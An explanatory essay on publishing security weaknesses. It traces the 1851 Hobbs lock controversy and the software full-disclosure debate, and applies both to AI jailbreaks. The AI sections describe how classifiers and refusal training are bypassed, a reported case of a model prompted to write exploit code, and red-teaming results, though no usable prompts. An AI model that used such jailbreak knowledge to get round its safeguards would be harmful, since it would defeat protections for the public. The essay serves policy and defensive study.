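# Publishing Security Weaknesses: The Lock Debates, Software Disclosure and AI Jailbreaks

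## What can be disclosed about a lock, a program or an AI model

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a security weakness in a product. Whoever finds one has to decide how much to tell, whom to tell and when. Security professionals have argued over these decisions since at least 1851, when an American locksmith opened two British locks that the public thought were unpickable. Software researchers later took up the same argument, and it now extends to AI models because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block.

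Most positions in the dispute fall into three groups. Advocates of full disclosure would publish the details of a weakness, whether or not a fix exists, so that customers can judge their own risk and press the maker to improve. Advocates of trade secrecy, including the locksmiths whom the security writer Schneier criticised in *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003), would share the details only among professionals and makers, so that criminals do not learn of them. Advocates of coordinated disclosure would tell the maker first and publish after a fix or an agreed time, so that attackers do not learn of the weakness before anyone has had a chance to repair the product.

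Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC, a US centre that has mediated between finders and software makers since 1988, dropped the older name. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, what counts as responsible depends on the speaker's values. Makers think it is responsible to wait for a patch before publishing, while finders think it is responsible to patch faster.

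### Vulnerabilities, exploits and fixes

A vulnerability is a weakness in a lock, a program or an AI safeguard that lets someone do what the product should prevent. An exploit is a working method or tool that uses the vulnerability. A fix removes the weakness or stops attackers from using it. A finder may know of a vulnerability without having an exploit for it, or may describe the vulnerability in public and keep the exploit private.

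Master-keyed locks are a simple mechanical example. Each ordinary key opens one door, and a master key opens every door in the building. The computer scientist Blaze (2003) reported in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that anyone with access to a single lock and its key can derive the master key for the whole system. The vulnerability is in the lock's design, the exploit is the procedure for deriving the master key, and the fix is a lock of a different design. Several resistant designs already existed but had sold poorly. Blaze assumed that locksmiths, criminals and college students had all worked out the method earlier. Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability.

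A software example, which Schneier also discusses, is the SQL Slammer worm of early 2003, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. The vulnerability was a flaw in Microsoft's database software, the worm carried the exploit, and the fix was an update that closed the flaw on every computer where someone installed it.

In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The model's safeguards should have blocked those requests. The gap in the safeguards was the vulnerability in Anthropic's product, and the prompting technique was the exploit. The software flaws that the model identified are also vulnerabilities, but in other people's programs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new filter that blocks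 the technique in over 99% of cases.

### How AI safeguards work and what a jailbreak does

Many of a model's dangerous abilities are also useful, so a developer cannot just remove them all. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Developers therefore leave such abilities in place and try to control when the model uses them.

Developers guard against misuse of an AI model in layers. They train the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, check what users send and what the model sends back, and block whatever looks dangerous. Developers also monitor for misuse by searching records of past use for suspicious patterns. Anthropic also lists access controls, which limit who may use a model at all. A harmful request has to get through all of these layers, but each layer sometimes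 fails.

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the refusals would frustrate users with legitimate work. Some harmful requests will still get through. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that a machine learning system learns from examples roughly where the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests lies, and that better examples make the boundary sharper but never exact. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

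A jailbreak deliberately exploits those errors. Typically the user wraps a forbidden request in other text, and the model answers a question it would have declined if asked plainly. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines the term more broadly to include tampering with the model's own files. Here the word refers only to prompting.

Jailbreaks differ in reach. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works for only a few, perhaps only one. CNAS describes an early universal jailbreak from ChatGPT's first months, a block of text that users could attach to almost any question, including those about hacking, weapons or sexual content. Anthropic identifies a still weaker group, minor jailbreaks, which only reach into the safety margin and so obtain answers that are probably harmless. The company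 put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in that group. It has since drafted a severity scale with four factors, including breadth and uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model beyond what other available tools already allow.

Universal jailbreaks are harder to find than narrow ones, though how much harder changes from month to month. CNAS cites a test that Anthropic reported in January 2026. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

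Jailbreaks also do not work every time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 264 hazardous requests. Each model received every request first in plain form and then reworked with techniques already in circulation. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to about 19% with the reworked requests. It fell on three of the larger models, possibly because they decline anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

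### How much a finder can tell

"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean very different things. A finder can stop at any of five levels of detail:

1. That a weakness exists. CERT/CC notes that some software reports go no further than a warning about a particular product. The AI equivalent is a statement that a certain model's safeguards fail on, say, questions about weapons.
2. The general class of the weakness. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the broad kinds of framing that got past their safeguards and withholds the wording.
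3. The method, in enough detail for a skilled reader to reproduce it. Blaze published at this level about master keys. For a model, the method is the procedure that turns a forbidden request into one that gets an answer.
4. A working exploit. For a program this is usually "proof-of-concept" code, for a lock a ready-made tool or key, and for a model the exact prompt. The reader needs little skill beyond copying.
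5. The harmful output that the finder obtained, such as the instructions that the model wrote.

The fifth level hardly arises with locks, because people learn nothing from an open door. With an AI model, the output may be the most dangerous item to disclose, and repairing the model later does not remove it from circulation. The third and fourth levels are also harder to rank for AI than for software. A developer can quickly block one published prompt, whereas a published method may let readers produce new prompts after the block. But far more people can paste a prompt than can follow a method, so CNAS treats an openly published prompt as having spread further than an openly published technique.

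Full disclosure of a software flaw normally runs to the fourth level. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* contrasts it with limited disclosure, in which the finder withholds the exploit code or other technical details to slow attackers down but still tells users enough to protect themselves. A report must also be specific enough to make someone act, which is its purpose, as CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* points out.

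That lower bound applies differently to AI. Users cannot fix a flawed chatbot themselves, as the owner of a flawed lock can by replacing it, so publishing details of a jailbreak is justified only if it lets researchers check the finding, informs buyers, or puts pressure on the developer.

Many AI researchers currently stop at the second level. Maple and colleagues publish overall grades for each model, broad categories of attack and their scoring rules, but withhold exact prompts, reusable templates, code and the procedures for reworking requests. They do this partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers could train their models on the published prompts and score better without becoming safer. They even withhold part of the first level, which model fails on which kind of harm, because their measurements are still too rough to give reliable margins of error. JailbreakBench, an older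 benchmark, instead requires researchers to release their attack prompts so that others can reproduce the results.

### Who can be told

The possible recipients are the maker, other affected makers, government, vetted researchers and everyone.

The maker is the obvious one to tell about a weakness because it is usually best placed to repair the product. Some makers invite reports through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities under set terms.

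When several products share a weakness, the finder may have more than one maker to tell. This happens in software when many companies build the same component into their programs, and in AI because a prompt that works on one model often works on others. A CERT/CC notice on two jailbreaks lists eight affected products for one, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven for the other. A conscientious finder might want to alert a dozen organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that this could take a day or more of filling in forms.

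Governments have an interest in weaknesses that threaten the public, and CNAS wants two US agencies to receive and assess reports of new jailbreaks. Only the authorities should receive child sexual abuse material, and the reporting tool that Zhu and colleagues built directs reporters to them instead of accepting it.

Vetted researchers can check a finding without it being made public. Maple and colleagues share their full evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Software makers sometimes also warn their customers privately. This is feasible when the maker can reach every customer, but it rarely is for widely used software.

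A finder can give different recipients different levels of detail. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, has a public set of materials with sanitised prompts and a restricted set with full transcripts, which goes only to the affected companies and, in confidence, to peer reviewers. The finder can also agree an embargo with the maker, under which they keep a reported vulnerability from the public for a set period. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose varying the recipients, detail and timing together for jailbreaks. Developers, other affected companies and governments could hear of a jailbreak at once, the public would get a high-level account after a fix or a set period, and the full prompts and harmful outputs would stay private.

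### How each product gets fixed

How a product gets repaired determines what recipients can do with a report. CERT/CC distinguishes the product, which is the design the maker sells, from the instance, which is one particular copy in use. A maker can correct the design in a week while millions of flawed copies remain in use.

Fixing a flaw in a mechanical lock means replacing metal parts. WIRED's *Medeco Readies Assembly-Line Fix for DefCon Lock Hack* (2007) reports that the lockmaker Medeco developed a hardware fix for a suspected deadbolt flaw within days and hoped to have it on the factory floor by that Friday. A change on the assembly line protects future buyers, but a lock already on a door stays the same until its owner pays for new parts.

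Electronic locks can also be slow to fix once a weakness is found. Researchers told the lockmaker dormakaba in September 2022 that forged keycards could open its Saflok hotel locks. More than three million of these were in use in 131 countries, according to *A Vulnerability in Hotel RFID Door Locks Opens All Rooms*. ASIS International's *Security Vulnerability Allows Attackers Unlock Hotel Rooms* reports that hotels began upgrading in November 2023, but only 36% of the locks had been updated or replaced by March 2024, when the researchers published limited details. Technicians had to go from door to door, and some older locks needed new hardware. Schneier (2024), in *Entries Tagged "locks"*, guessed that many locks would never be fixed.

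A software maker can offer an update to every user at once, but users still have to install it. Many delay unless they have a good reason not to, and CERT/CC finds that news of the vulnerability often persuades them. CERT/CC therefore advises makers against silent fixes, which are updates that fix a vulnerability without mentioning it. But attackers read the same announcements, and Anthropic notes that they can sometimes build an exploit just by studying the update.

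A hosted AI model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can change it for every user at once. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within three weeks of the model's release, and no user had to install anything. The classifier was aimed at one jailbreak technique, and it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It is disputed whether developers can block whole classes of jailbreak as quickly. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block an entire class after seeing a few examples.

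The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but it cannot change or recall the copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on one of those copies will continue to work for as long as someone keeps the files. Anyone running a copy can also leave out the classifiers that a hosting company would add, or alter the model's files to weaken its safety training.

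## The lock controversy of 1851 and the argument it started

In the summer of 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened locks from Chubb and Bramah, the two makers the British public trusted most. Newspapers argued for months over whether he had done it fairly. A longer argument followed over whether anyone should have explained how he did it.

### The two locks

Most British locks at the time were warded, meaning that fixed metal obstacles inside blocked any key without matching slots. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a study of lock-picking contests drawn mainly from the Chubb company's archive, describes two easy ways round them. A thief could press a wax-covered blank key against the obstacles and copy the marks, or slip a thin hook past them and move the bolt directly.

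Chubb's lock used six levers, called tumblers, instead. The key had to lift each tumbler to its own exact height, no higher or lower, before the bolt could move. The lock also had a "detector", which Jeremiah Chubb patented in 1818. If anyone lifted a tumbler too far, the detector jammed the bolt. The right key then had to be turned backwards before it would open the lock, so the owner knew that someone had tampered with it.

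The firm had some evidence that this worked. In the discussion printed with John Chubb's *On the Construction of Locks and Keys* (1850), a paper for the Institution of Civil Engineers, an engineer told of a convict on a prison ship at Portsmouth. The convict, a locksmith by trade, had boasted that he could pick a Chubb as easily as a Bramah. He received tools, a second lock to study, and the promise of £100 and a free pardon if he succeeded, but he gave up after two or three months.

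Bramah's lock has a small tubular key that pushes a ring of sliders inwards, each to a different depth. The barrel in the middle turns only when every slider is at the right depth. From about 1817 the sliders also had false notches, shallower than the true ones, which let the barrel turn slightly and then held it fast. The padlock in the window of Bramah's shop in Piccadilly had eighteen sliders, and *National Insecurity* (Kastner, 2006) puts the number of possible settings at more than 470 million. A sign beside the padlock offered 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make an instrument that would open it.

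In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd calculated how long it would take to try every setting of an American bank lock whose key had parts that the owner could rearrange. Six parts have 720 arrangements, so a thief who tried one a minute would need at most twelve hours. Trying every arrangement would take seven years with ten parts and 2.5 million years with fifteen. A large number of arrangements protects a lock only from someone who tries them one after another.

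Hobbs worked on one slider at a time. No workshop can make eighteen sliders perfectly alike, so when a picker puts steady turning pressure on the lock, one slider takes more of the strain and feels stiffer than the rest. The picker moves that slider until it loosens, then looks for the next stiff one. The work therefore grows with the number of sliders, not the number of possible combinations. Locksmiths called this the tentative method. Hobbs held that it would open any lock in which the picker could feel pressure on the bolt through the parts that the key touches.

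### A warning in 1850

British engineers had heard much of this a year earlier. When John Chubb read his paper, a Mr Hodge told the meeting that in America he had repeatedly seen people take impressions from the inside of locks with twelve or fourteen tumblers. The locks were close imitations of Chubb's, including the detector. Hodge offered to bring over a man from New York who could pick them. The method he described differed from the one Hobbs later used, but he was right that such locks could be picked.

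Those at the meeting did not believe him. The engineer Joseph Whitworth thought that Chubb's locks could not be picked this way while the detector was working properly. Robert Stephenson, the railway engineer, said the Institution had a duty to declare that nobody had ever picked a genuine Chubb lock. Chubb attributed the American stories to counterfeits that carried his firm's name.

Another speaker, John Farey, described the tentative method, in which someone might open a Bramah lock by feeling for the slider that resisted. He dismissed the idea because it required an inaccuracy that he thought "could not happen with Bramah's workmanship". Farey was not the first to describe the method. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Lock* (1860) points out that the previous edition had explained it nearly thirty years before. A correct description had been in print for decades, and some of the best engineers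 in Britain had discussed the method, but no one had thought that the locks needed changing.

Chubb was willing to expose the weaknesses of other people's locks. In the same discussion he called the locks at Pentonville Prison "absolutely worthless" and produced a common burglar's tool that would easily open one. An appendix to his paper reprints an account of how burglars plan a bank robbery, and its writer saw "no harm in calling attention" to such things.

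### How Hobbs opened them

Hobbs had come to London for the Great Exhibition to promote a bank lock made by his New York employers, Day & Newell. Kastner explains that he planned to do this by publicly showing that rival locks were inadequate. He told a group of scientific men at the Crystal Palace that every lock made in Britain was easy to pick, and he opened a Chubb detector lock for them in a few minutes.

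People who had not been there doubted the story. So on 21 July Hobbs wrote to the Chubb firm, inviting it to watch him try to pick one of its locks the next day. The lock was on the iron door of a strong room for valuable papers in Great George Street, Westminster. Nobody from the firm came. Eleven witnesses signed a statement that Hobbs began at 11.35 a.m., unlocked the door within 25 minutes, and then locked it again with his instruments in seven minutes, without damage. He did not set off the detector.

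One witness was Paul Hodge, probably the man the engineers had disbelieved the year before. On 30 June he had given a talk in London explaining the tentative method, and the printed report included drawings of the tools. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856), Price believed that Hodge was the first to make the method public in Britain, but the encyclopaedia had already done so.

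The Bramah contest was more formal. The engineer George Rennie, Professor Edward Cowper of King's College London and a Dr Black of Kentucky ran it as arbitrators. In an upstairs room at Bramah's shop, they enclosed the padlock in wood so that Hobbs could reach little more than the keyhole, and they sealed the key away. He had thirty days and worked alone.

He started on 24 July, stopped while the two sides argued about inspections, resumed on 16 August and showed the open lock to two of the arbitrators on 23 August. By the arbitrators' count, he took sixteen days and spent 51 hours in the room. Encyclopaedia Britannica gives nineteen hours and adds that he would have been quicker if a tool had not broken. The arbitrators had him open the lock again, checked that the original key still worked, and on 2 September unanimously awarded him the 200 guineas.

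### What the makers objected

Chubb's defenders said that the lock in Great George Street was an ordinary one, not one prepared for a challenge, so Hobbs had proved nothing about the firm's best work. This objection is weak because customers relied on ordinary locks. The defenders also suspected that Hobbs might have had access to the lock beforehand, because the two sides had agreed no terms. A Mr Bell, who gave permission for the trial, said that Hobbs had examined only the keyhole, but the witnesses had only his word for this. Churchill found that the firm was still writing to the press about the episode in 1890.

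Bramah's firm paid the money but protested that nobody had watched Hobbs at work. It also complained that the arbitrators had not tried the key as soon as he finished, which gave him time to repair any damage. Finally, it objected that he had screwed apparatus to the wood around the lock, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door without being noticed.

The firm later added that the padlock was too old to be a fair test. It said the lock was about forty years old and had iron sliders, where newer locks had steel ones. It also said the keyhole was three times too large, the barrel was half its proper length, and one notch was twice its proper width. The firm said it had since corrected all these defects.

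In a note that Price printed, Hobbs said that the padlock was in every respect the same as the locks that Bramah was then selling. Edmund Beckett Denison, who wrote for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, had also watched Hobbs open a more recent Bramah lock in four minutes, though it had only eight sliders. Denison designed locks himself, so he was not a neutral witness. Bramah's firm replied that Hobbs's best workman had failed to pick an ordinary Bramah box lock, and that another man had failed after keeping a Bramah lock for twelve months and working on it in the evenings.

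Both sides may well have been telling the truth, because an exceptional picker could quickly open a lock that a competent locksmith could not open at all. Hobbs had refuted the claim on the sign, but he had not shown that many thieves could open the lock. A lock that takes 51 undisturbed hours to open is still good protection against burglars, and the Exhibition's jury doubted whether success under such conditions proved a lock insecure. The Chubb lock is harder to defend, because a burglar could easily have the 25 minutes needed to open it.

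### Who wrote the *Treatise*

The best-known defence of publishing such weaknesses is in the first chapter of the *Rudimentary Treatise* (1853). Its line about rogues is usually credited to Hobbs alone, but the editor's preface contradicts this.

The editor, Charles Tomlinson, was planning an encyclopaedia article on locks in August 1852. He asked Cowper, the professor who had helped judge the Bramah contest, whether he should explain the defects of English locks to general readers. Cowper was strongly in favour because he thought exposure would benefit the public and prompt inventors to correct the defects. He introduced Tomlinson to Hobbs, who handed over his papers and said he hoped to publish a small book.

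Tomlinson had no time to write it, so he asked George Dodd to put the materials together and search for more. Tomlinson then revised Dodd's text. Hobbs read and annotated each sheet from the printer, and met Tomlinson to decide which of his changes to accept. The sentence about rogues was therefore probably written by Dodd, or perhaps Tomlinson, and approved by Hobbs.

Hobbs's share in the book matters because he now competed with the firms it criticised. He had stayed in London and set up his own lock company. Hobbs and Dodd find fault with the new Chubb locks, partly by comparing them with Hobbs's, and describe his steam-powered factory admiringly. One reviewer, whom Churchill quotes, thought the book could be accused of bias but did not see how anyone could have avoided this.

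As a precaution, Tomlinson had the publisher, John Weale, write to Bramah and Chubb before printing to ask what they had improved since the Exhibition, and he printed both replies in full. Bramah's list of the padlock's defects comes from one of these replies. This gave the makers a right of reply, but it was not yet coordinated disclosure. Hodge's drawings had been public for almost two years, so neither firm gained time to repair its locks before outsiders heard of the method.

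### The argument for publicity

In the chapter, Hobbs and Dodd answer "many well-meaning persons" who thought that discussing how to defeat locks would teach people to be dishonest. Their first reply is that criminals have nothing to learn from the discussion. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they write, and were picking locks long before locksmiths talked about it among themselves. In a manual of 1767, the French scientist Réaumur had asked whether explaining how to open locks would give lessons to thieves, and answered that thieves were already better at it than he was.

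If that is so, ignorance harms only the honest. When a lock is less secure than its owner believes, dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit the weakness, so the owner needs to know about it to have a fair chance. Hobbs and Dodd compare this with a recent scandal over adulterated milk. Timid people had objected that the exposure would teach dairymen to cheat, but the dairymen already knew the tricks, and only the customers learned something they could use to protect themselves.

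The chapter's third claim, which repeats Cowper's advice, is that open discussion leads to progress because it "stimulates curiosity, and the curiosity stimulates invention". Hobbs and Dodd add that a lockmaker, unlike a dishonest milkman, usually believes what he says about his product, so correcting him doesn't amount to accusing him of fraud. They close by conceding that publicity might do some harm, but they expect the good to far outweigh it.

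The milk comparison has two weaknesses. The people who could misuse the knowledge were dairymen, and nearly all of them already had it. Burglars do not all share the same skills, so a method known to one expert may be new to a hundred others. A customer who learns about bad milk can also change dairy the same day at no cost, while the owner of a bad lock has to pay for a new one and is exposed until it arrives.

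The first claim is doubtful even for the tentative method, though a few people clearly did know it. Either shortly or some years before false notches were introduced, a man had advertised that he would open Bramah locks for owners who had lost their keys. But the convict at Portsmouth, a professional who stood to gain a pardon, did not make the method work on a Chubb lock. Denison remarked in Encyclopaedia Britannica that lock-pickers had fortunately not been bookish enough to read its earlier explanation of the method. If he was right, many rogues did not know the method even though it was in print.

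### What the other side said

Nobody seems to have answered the *Treatise* at similar length, and the opponents' views survive mostly as remarks in the press. *The Times* worried on 2 July 1851, three weeks before the Great George Street trial, that lock-picking would spread to people among whom "perfection in the operation is not at all to be desired" (quoted in Churchill). Churchill also found journalists who left the method out of their reports to avoid instructing burglars.

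In November 1852, *Fraser's Magazine* complained that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided they had the tools and the dexterity. Its writer knew that the method had been in an encyclopaedia for nearly twenty years, and thought it lucky that very few people had noticed. The objection holds even if the method was not secret, as long as far more people, thieves included, read about a sensation in the newspapers than read an old reference article.

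Hobbs and Dodd's book makes the most famous argument for openness, but it withholds one method of attack. A footnote to its description of a new lock by Denison mentions an extra part that guards against a skilful thief who sometimes has access to the lock while it is open. Such a thief might be able to make a false key by a method that "for obvious reasons, it is not advisable to publish". Denison would explain the extra part privately, but only to people who wanted to manufacture the lock.

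### Whether exposure improved the locks

The *Treatise* describes several cases that support the claim that exposure leads to better locks. The man who advertised his skill at picking Bramah locks damaged their sales, and within days or weeks a Bramah employee named Russell had devised the false notches, which cost nothing extra to make. In America, Robert Newell of Day & Newell picked a rival's lock and then his own, which led him to design the firm's bank lock.

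In his letter to Weale, Chubb responded to critics who had suggested that the detector could help a picker by showing how high each tumbler could go. He admitted that this was true "to a certain extent" of the original locks, but said that the firm had altered the parts so that a picker who felt the detector could no longer tell whether a tumbler was too high or too low. Hobbs may also have prompted an improvement in a lock by Edwin Cotterill of Birmingham. He had shown in public how to pick an early version with a piece of wood. By the time he tried again in 1854, Cotterill had added a second ring that Hobbs did not know about, and Hobbs could not open the lock in the 24 hours allowed.

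Other new locks were much less impressive. Hobbs and Dodd reviewed them critically in a chapter on improvements since 1851. One maker, Parnell, advertised a "patent defiance lock", but earlier inventors had patented the features he presented as new. Chubb brought out three improved locks, and Hobbs and Dodd doubted that any was an advance. They had an interest in saying so, but they also praised Denison's lock, which Hobbs's firm did not make.

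The Saxby lock shows how little some experts had learned from what was already published. The Society of Arts awarded it a medal and ten guineas in 1853, and Hobbs picked it in three minutes. It worked on the same principle as an American lock that Hobbs had described to the society in January 1852. He had explained how to pick the American lock in a talk in Liverpool that March.

Churchill examined the patent records as a whole and attributed less influence to the contests than Cowper did. Applications for lock patents rose sharply in the 1850s, and several of the designs were meant to defeat Hobbs's method, for instance by closing the keyhole against a second tool. But a law of 1852 had encouraged patent applications in general, so the contests cannot explain the whole increase. Most of the designs also adapted old safeguards rather than using a new principle.

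A more serious objection is that the makers may have been improving the wrong thing. The contests tested only whether someone could open a lock gently through the keyhole, and burglars seem rarely to have attacked good locks that way. In 1865 a gang robbed a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London, without touching the lock on the safe. They hammered wedges into the frame until they could wrench the door open. Churchill puts part of the blame on the contests, because they had kept manufacturers busy with locks while safe design fell behind.

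The evidence supports a narrower claim than the *Treatise* makes. Makers did respond to exposure, sometimes very quickly, when it threatened their sales, but they fixed only the particular weakness that someone had demonstrated. A printed description alone achieved little, as Farey's remarks had shown in 1850, and Hobbs had to open a famous lock before the makers acted.

### Contests as advertising

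Most of the people who exposed weak locks had something to sell. Displaying a lock could not prove its quality, because a lock does its work only when somebody attacks it. Buyers distrusted printed advertisements, so firms used contests to show that their own products were sound and their rivals' were not. Unknown makers had the most to gain, since they could win attention by beating a famous firm.

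This motive also determined which locks got tested. Another maker, Thomas Parsons, advertised a 1,000-guinea challenge on a poster. Somebody, presumably Chubb, wrote on it that the locks were not worth trying to pick because people would not buy them. A lock could therefore stay unpicked for years because no competitor cared about it, and a buyer had no way to tell this from real security.

The results of the contests were also often unclear. In 1854 John Goater, Chubb's foreman, publicly picked one of Hobbs's locks, and parts of the press celebrated a British victory over the Americans. Hobbs answered that the lock was a cheap model for drawers and tills, and that he had already disclosed the flaw publicly and corrected the design before Goater's attempt. Churchill thinks Hobbs had good grounds for disputing the result, but most commentators ignored them. Even so, the correction did not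 help people who already owned the lock.

Later that year, Goater picked one of Parnell's locks in front of a crowd at the Crystal Palace, which had by then moved to Sydenham. Parnell said somebody must have tampered with the lock, and won a libel case against Goater. By this time each side was accusing the other of fraud. Churchill concludes that the contests did less for buyers' confidence than the makers had hoped. Buyers who followed the dispute in the newspapers could not easily learn which lock was best.

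The contests did sell locks. Chubb's sales roughly doubled between 1850–51 and 1860–61, even though Hobbs had publicly opened its best-known product. The economy was growing too, but Churchill thinks the contests encouraged customers to replace old locks with the latest models.

Those customers were mainly bankers, jewellers and merchants. Most households kept using warded locks because they were far cheaper, though locksmiths had understood their faults since the previous century. Many cheap locks came from Willenhall in Staffordshire, where small masters and their apprentices filed parts by hand, sometimes for sixteen hours a day or more. Hobbs and Dodd doubted that any factory could undercut these workshops, and estimated that thousands of common locks were sold for every few tens of better ones.

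## The case for open publication

Advocates of full disclosure have built on the reasoning of the 1853 *Treatise*. They argue that criminals find weaknesses for themselves, so secrecy restrains only honest people, and that users bear the risk and are entitled to judge it. They also argue that makers fix only the weaknesses that embarrass them, and that nobody learns to build secure products without studying the attacks that defeated earlier ones.

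A person can reject any of these arguments and still accept the others. They also justify publishing different amounts of detail. A user mainly needs to know that a product is unsafe, while a researcher testing a new defence needs the attack itself.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Advocates of openness most often cite a rule about military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The only secret should be the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can remember and change whenever they like. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule more briefly, saying that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system.

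Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army that issues a cipher to thousands of people cannot stop the enemy from capturing the instructions or bribing a clerk. The army can change a key the same day the enemy learns it, but if it relied on keeping the whole method secret, it has to replace the method and retrain everyone who uses it.

Bramah's lock was meant to work in a similar way, with the depths of the cuts in each key as the only secret. Keeping the design private would not have stopped Hobbs's method, because a thief could buy a lock and study it.

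Kerckhoffs asked designers for a system that would stay secure even if its method became public. He did not require them to publish the method, so an army with such a system may still keep its method private as an extra obstacle. People sometimes cite him as if he had told finders to publish every flaw at once, but he did not discuss what to do when somebody discovers that a product already in use fails his test. Whether to tell everyone today or in three months depends on how quickly the owners can get a repair and on who else knows about the flaw.

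A company that says publication would ruin its product's security is open to criticism, because it is admitting that the security depends on attackers' ignorance.

AI safeguards fit Kerckhoffs's principle badly because they have no key, meaning a secret that differs for each customer and can be replaced after a leak. They consist of training and classifiers that work in much the same way for every user, and an attacker learns something about them from each attempt. Strictly applied, the principle would require safeguards that hold even against someone who knows exactly how they work. Nobody can build those yet, so developers rely partly on attackers not knowing where the gaps are. Kerckhoffs would have considered that reliance a defect, but publishing a current jailbreak would not remove it.

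### Why Bugtraq began

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told the maker privately and did nothing more. Schneier (2001) recalls in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that CERT/CC later became the clearing house for such reports. It checked each report, alerted the makers and published the details once a fix was available.

The last step was the weak point, because a maker could keep a flaw hidden indefinitely by doing nothing. Schneier writes that some companies threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and that many flaws went unfixed for years.

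Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 out of frustration with this arrangement. Subscribers discussed security holes in Unix, the family of operating systems that ran many networked computers at the time. They described the holes, how to exploit them and how to close them, and they did not need the maker's consent to post. Elias Levy, who later moderated the list, recalled that makers were producing hardly any patches, so subscribers concentrated on fixing the software themselves.

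Many of these readers ran the vulnerable machines and had the skill to protect them by turning off a service, changing a setting or sometimes editing the program. To do this, they needed the same details an attacker would use. InfoWorld's *The full disclosure debate*, a column by a former advocate, gives the same two aims of making the maker act faster and helping administrators prepare defences.

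The movement for open publication began as a reaction to private reporting without a deadline. Private reporting with a deadline became common only later, so the failures of the early 1990s are not evidence against it.

### Schneier's argument

By 2001 software makers were objecting to open publication. Schneier (2001) answered Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre and had called the publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy". Culp thought everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves and stopped arming hackers.

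Schneier states the opposite view most clearly in *Debating Full Disclosure*, a January 2007 essay that calls full disclosure "a damned good idea". He argues that secrecy protects people only if hackers cannot find vulnerabilities on their own and companies will spend time and money fixing vulnerabilities that remain secret. He thinks both assumptions are false.

His point about hackers applies even if only a few skilled attackers know a flaw, because they can use it for months against people who have no reason to look for a break-in. Secrecy then does not stop the most capable attackers, though it may well keep out the less capable ones.

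Schneier makes an economic argument about the companies. A flaw in a program mostly hurts the customers, a cost to others that economists call an externality, so the company has little reason to pay for a repair. Bad publicity does hurt the company, and if a finder publishes the flaw, the publicity gets worse until a patch is the cheapest way to end it.

Schneier supports this with a short history. When researchers reported flaws privately, companies ignored them. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical" and did nothing. Patches became routine only after researchers published the full details. If this history is right, it explains why advocates insisted on so much detail, since a maker could not deny an attack that any competent reader could repeat.

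The essay also says that secrecy keeps people from judging their own risk. In *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, published the same month, Rich (2007) replied that most end users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves. They depend on the maker for a solution, and until one arrives, attackers have the details too. He objected most to what he called "no-knock" disclosure, where the finder publishes everything before reporting the weakness to the maker.

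Rich is right about most private users, but other readers used this information more. *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, a column from the team behind the security handbook *Hacking Exposed*, says that many readers had written in about persuading their companies' chief information officers to take security seriously. For some administrators, a published attack was the last hope of getting senior managers to act. Such an administrator protects hundreds of colleagues who never read about the attack. The letters came from people who liked the column, so they show that publication sometimes worked this way, but not how often.

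Others in the trade noticed early that a credible threat to publish may be enough to force makers to act, without publication itself. In August 2006, after two researchers had presented flaws in device drivers at the Black Hat security conference without giving full details, Schneier complained that only full disclosure made vendors fix their products. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) replied that the threat of full disclosure, and of its effect on customers, forced vendors to act.

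Schneier's essay five months later largely accepts this. He calls giving the maker a head start a good idea, but only as long as full disclosure remains the threat. This position is more modest than Bugtraq's, and stronger. Most finders can report privately if makers believe that some will publish when nothing happens. If everyone promised never to publish, makers could easily ignore private reports again.

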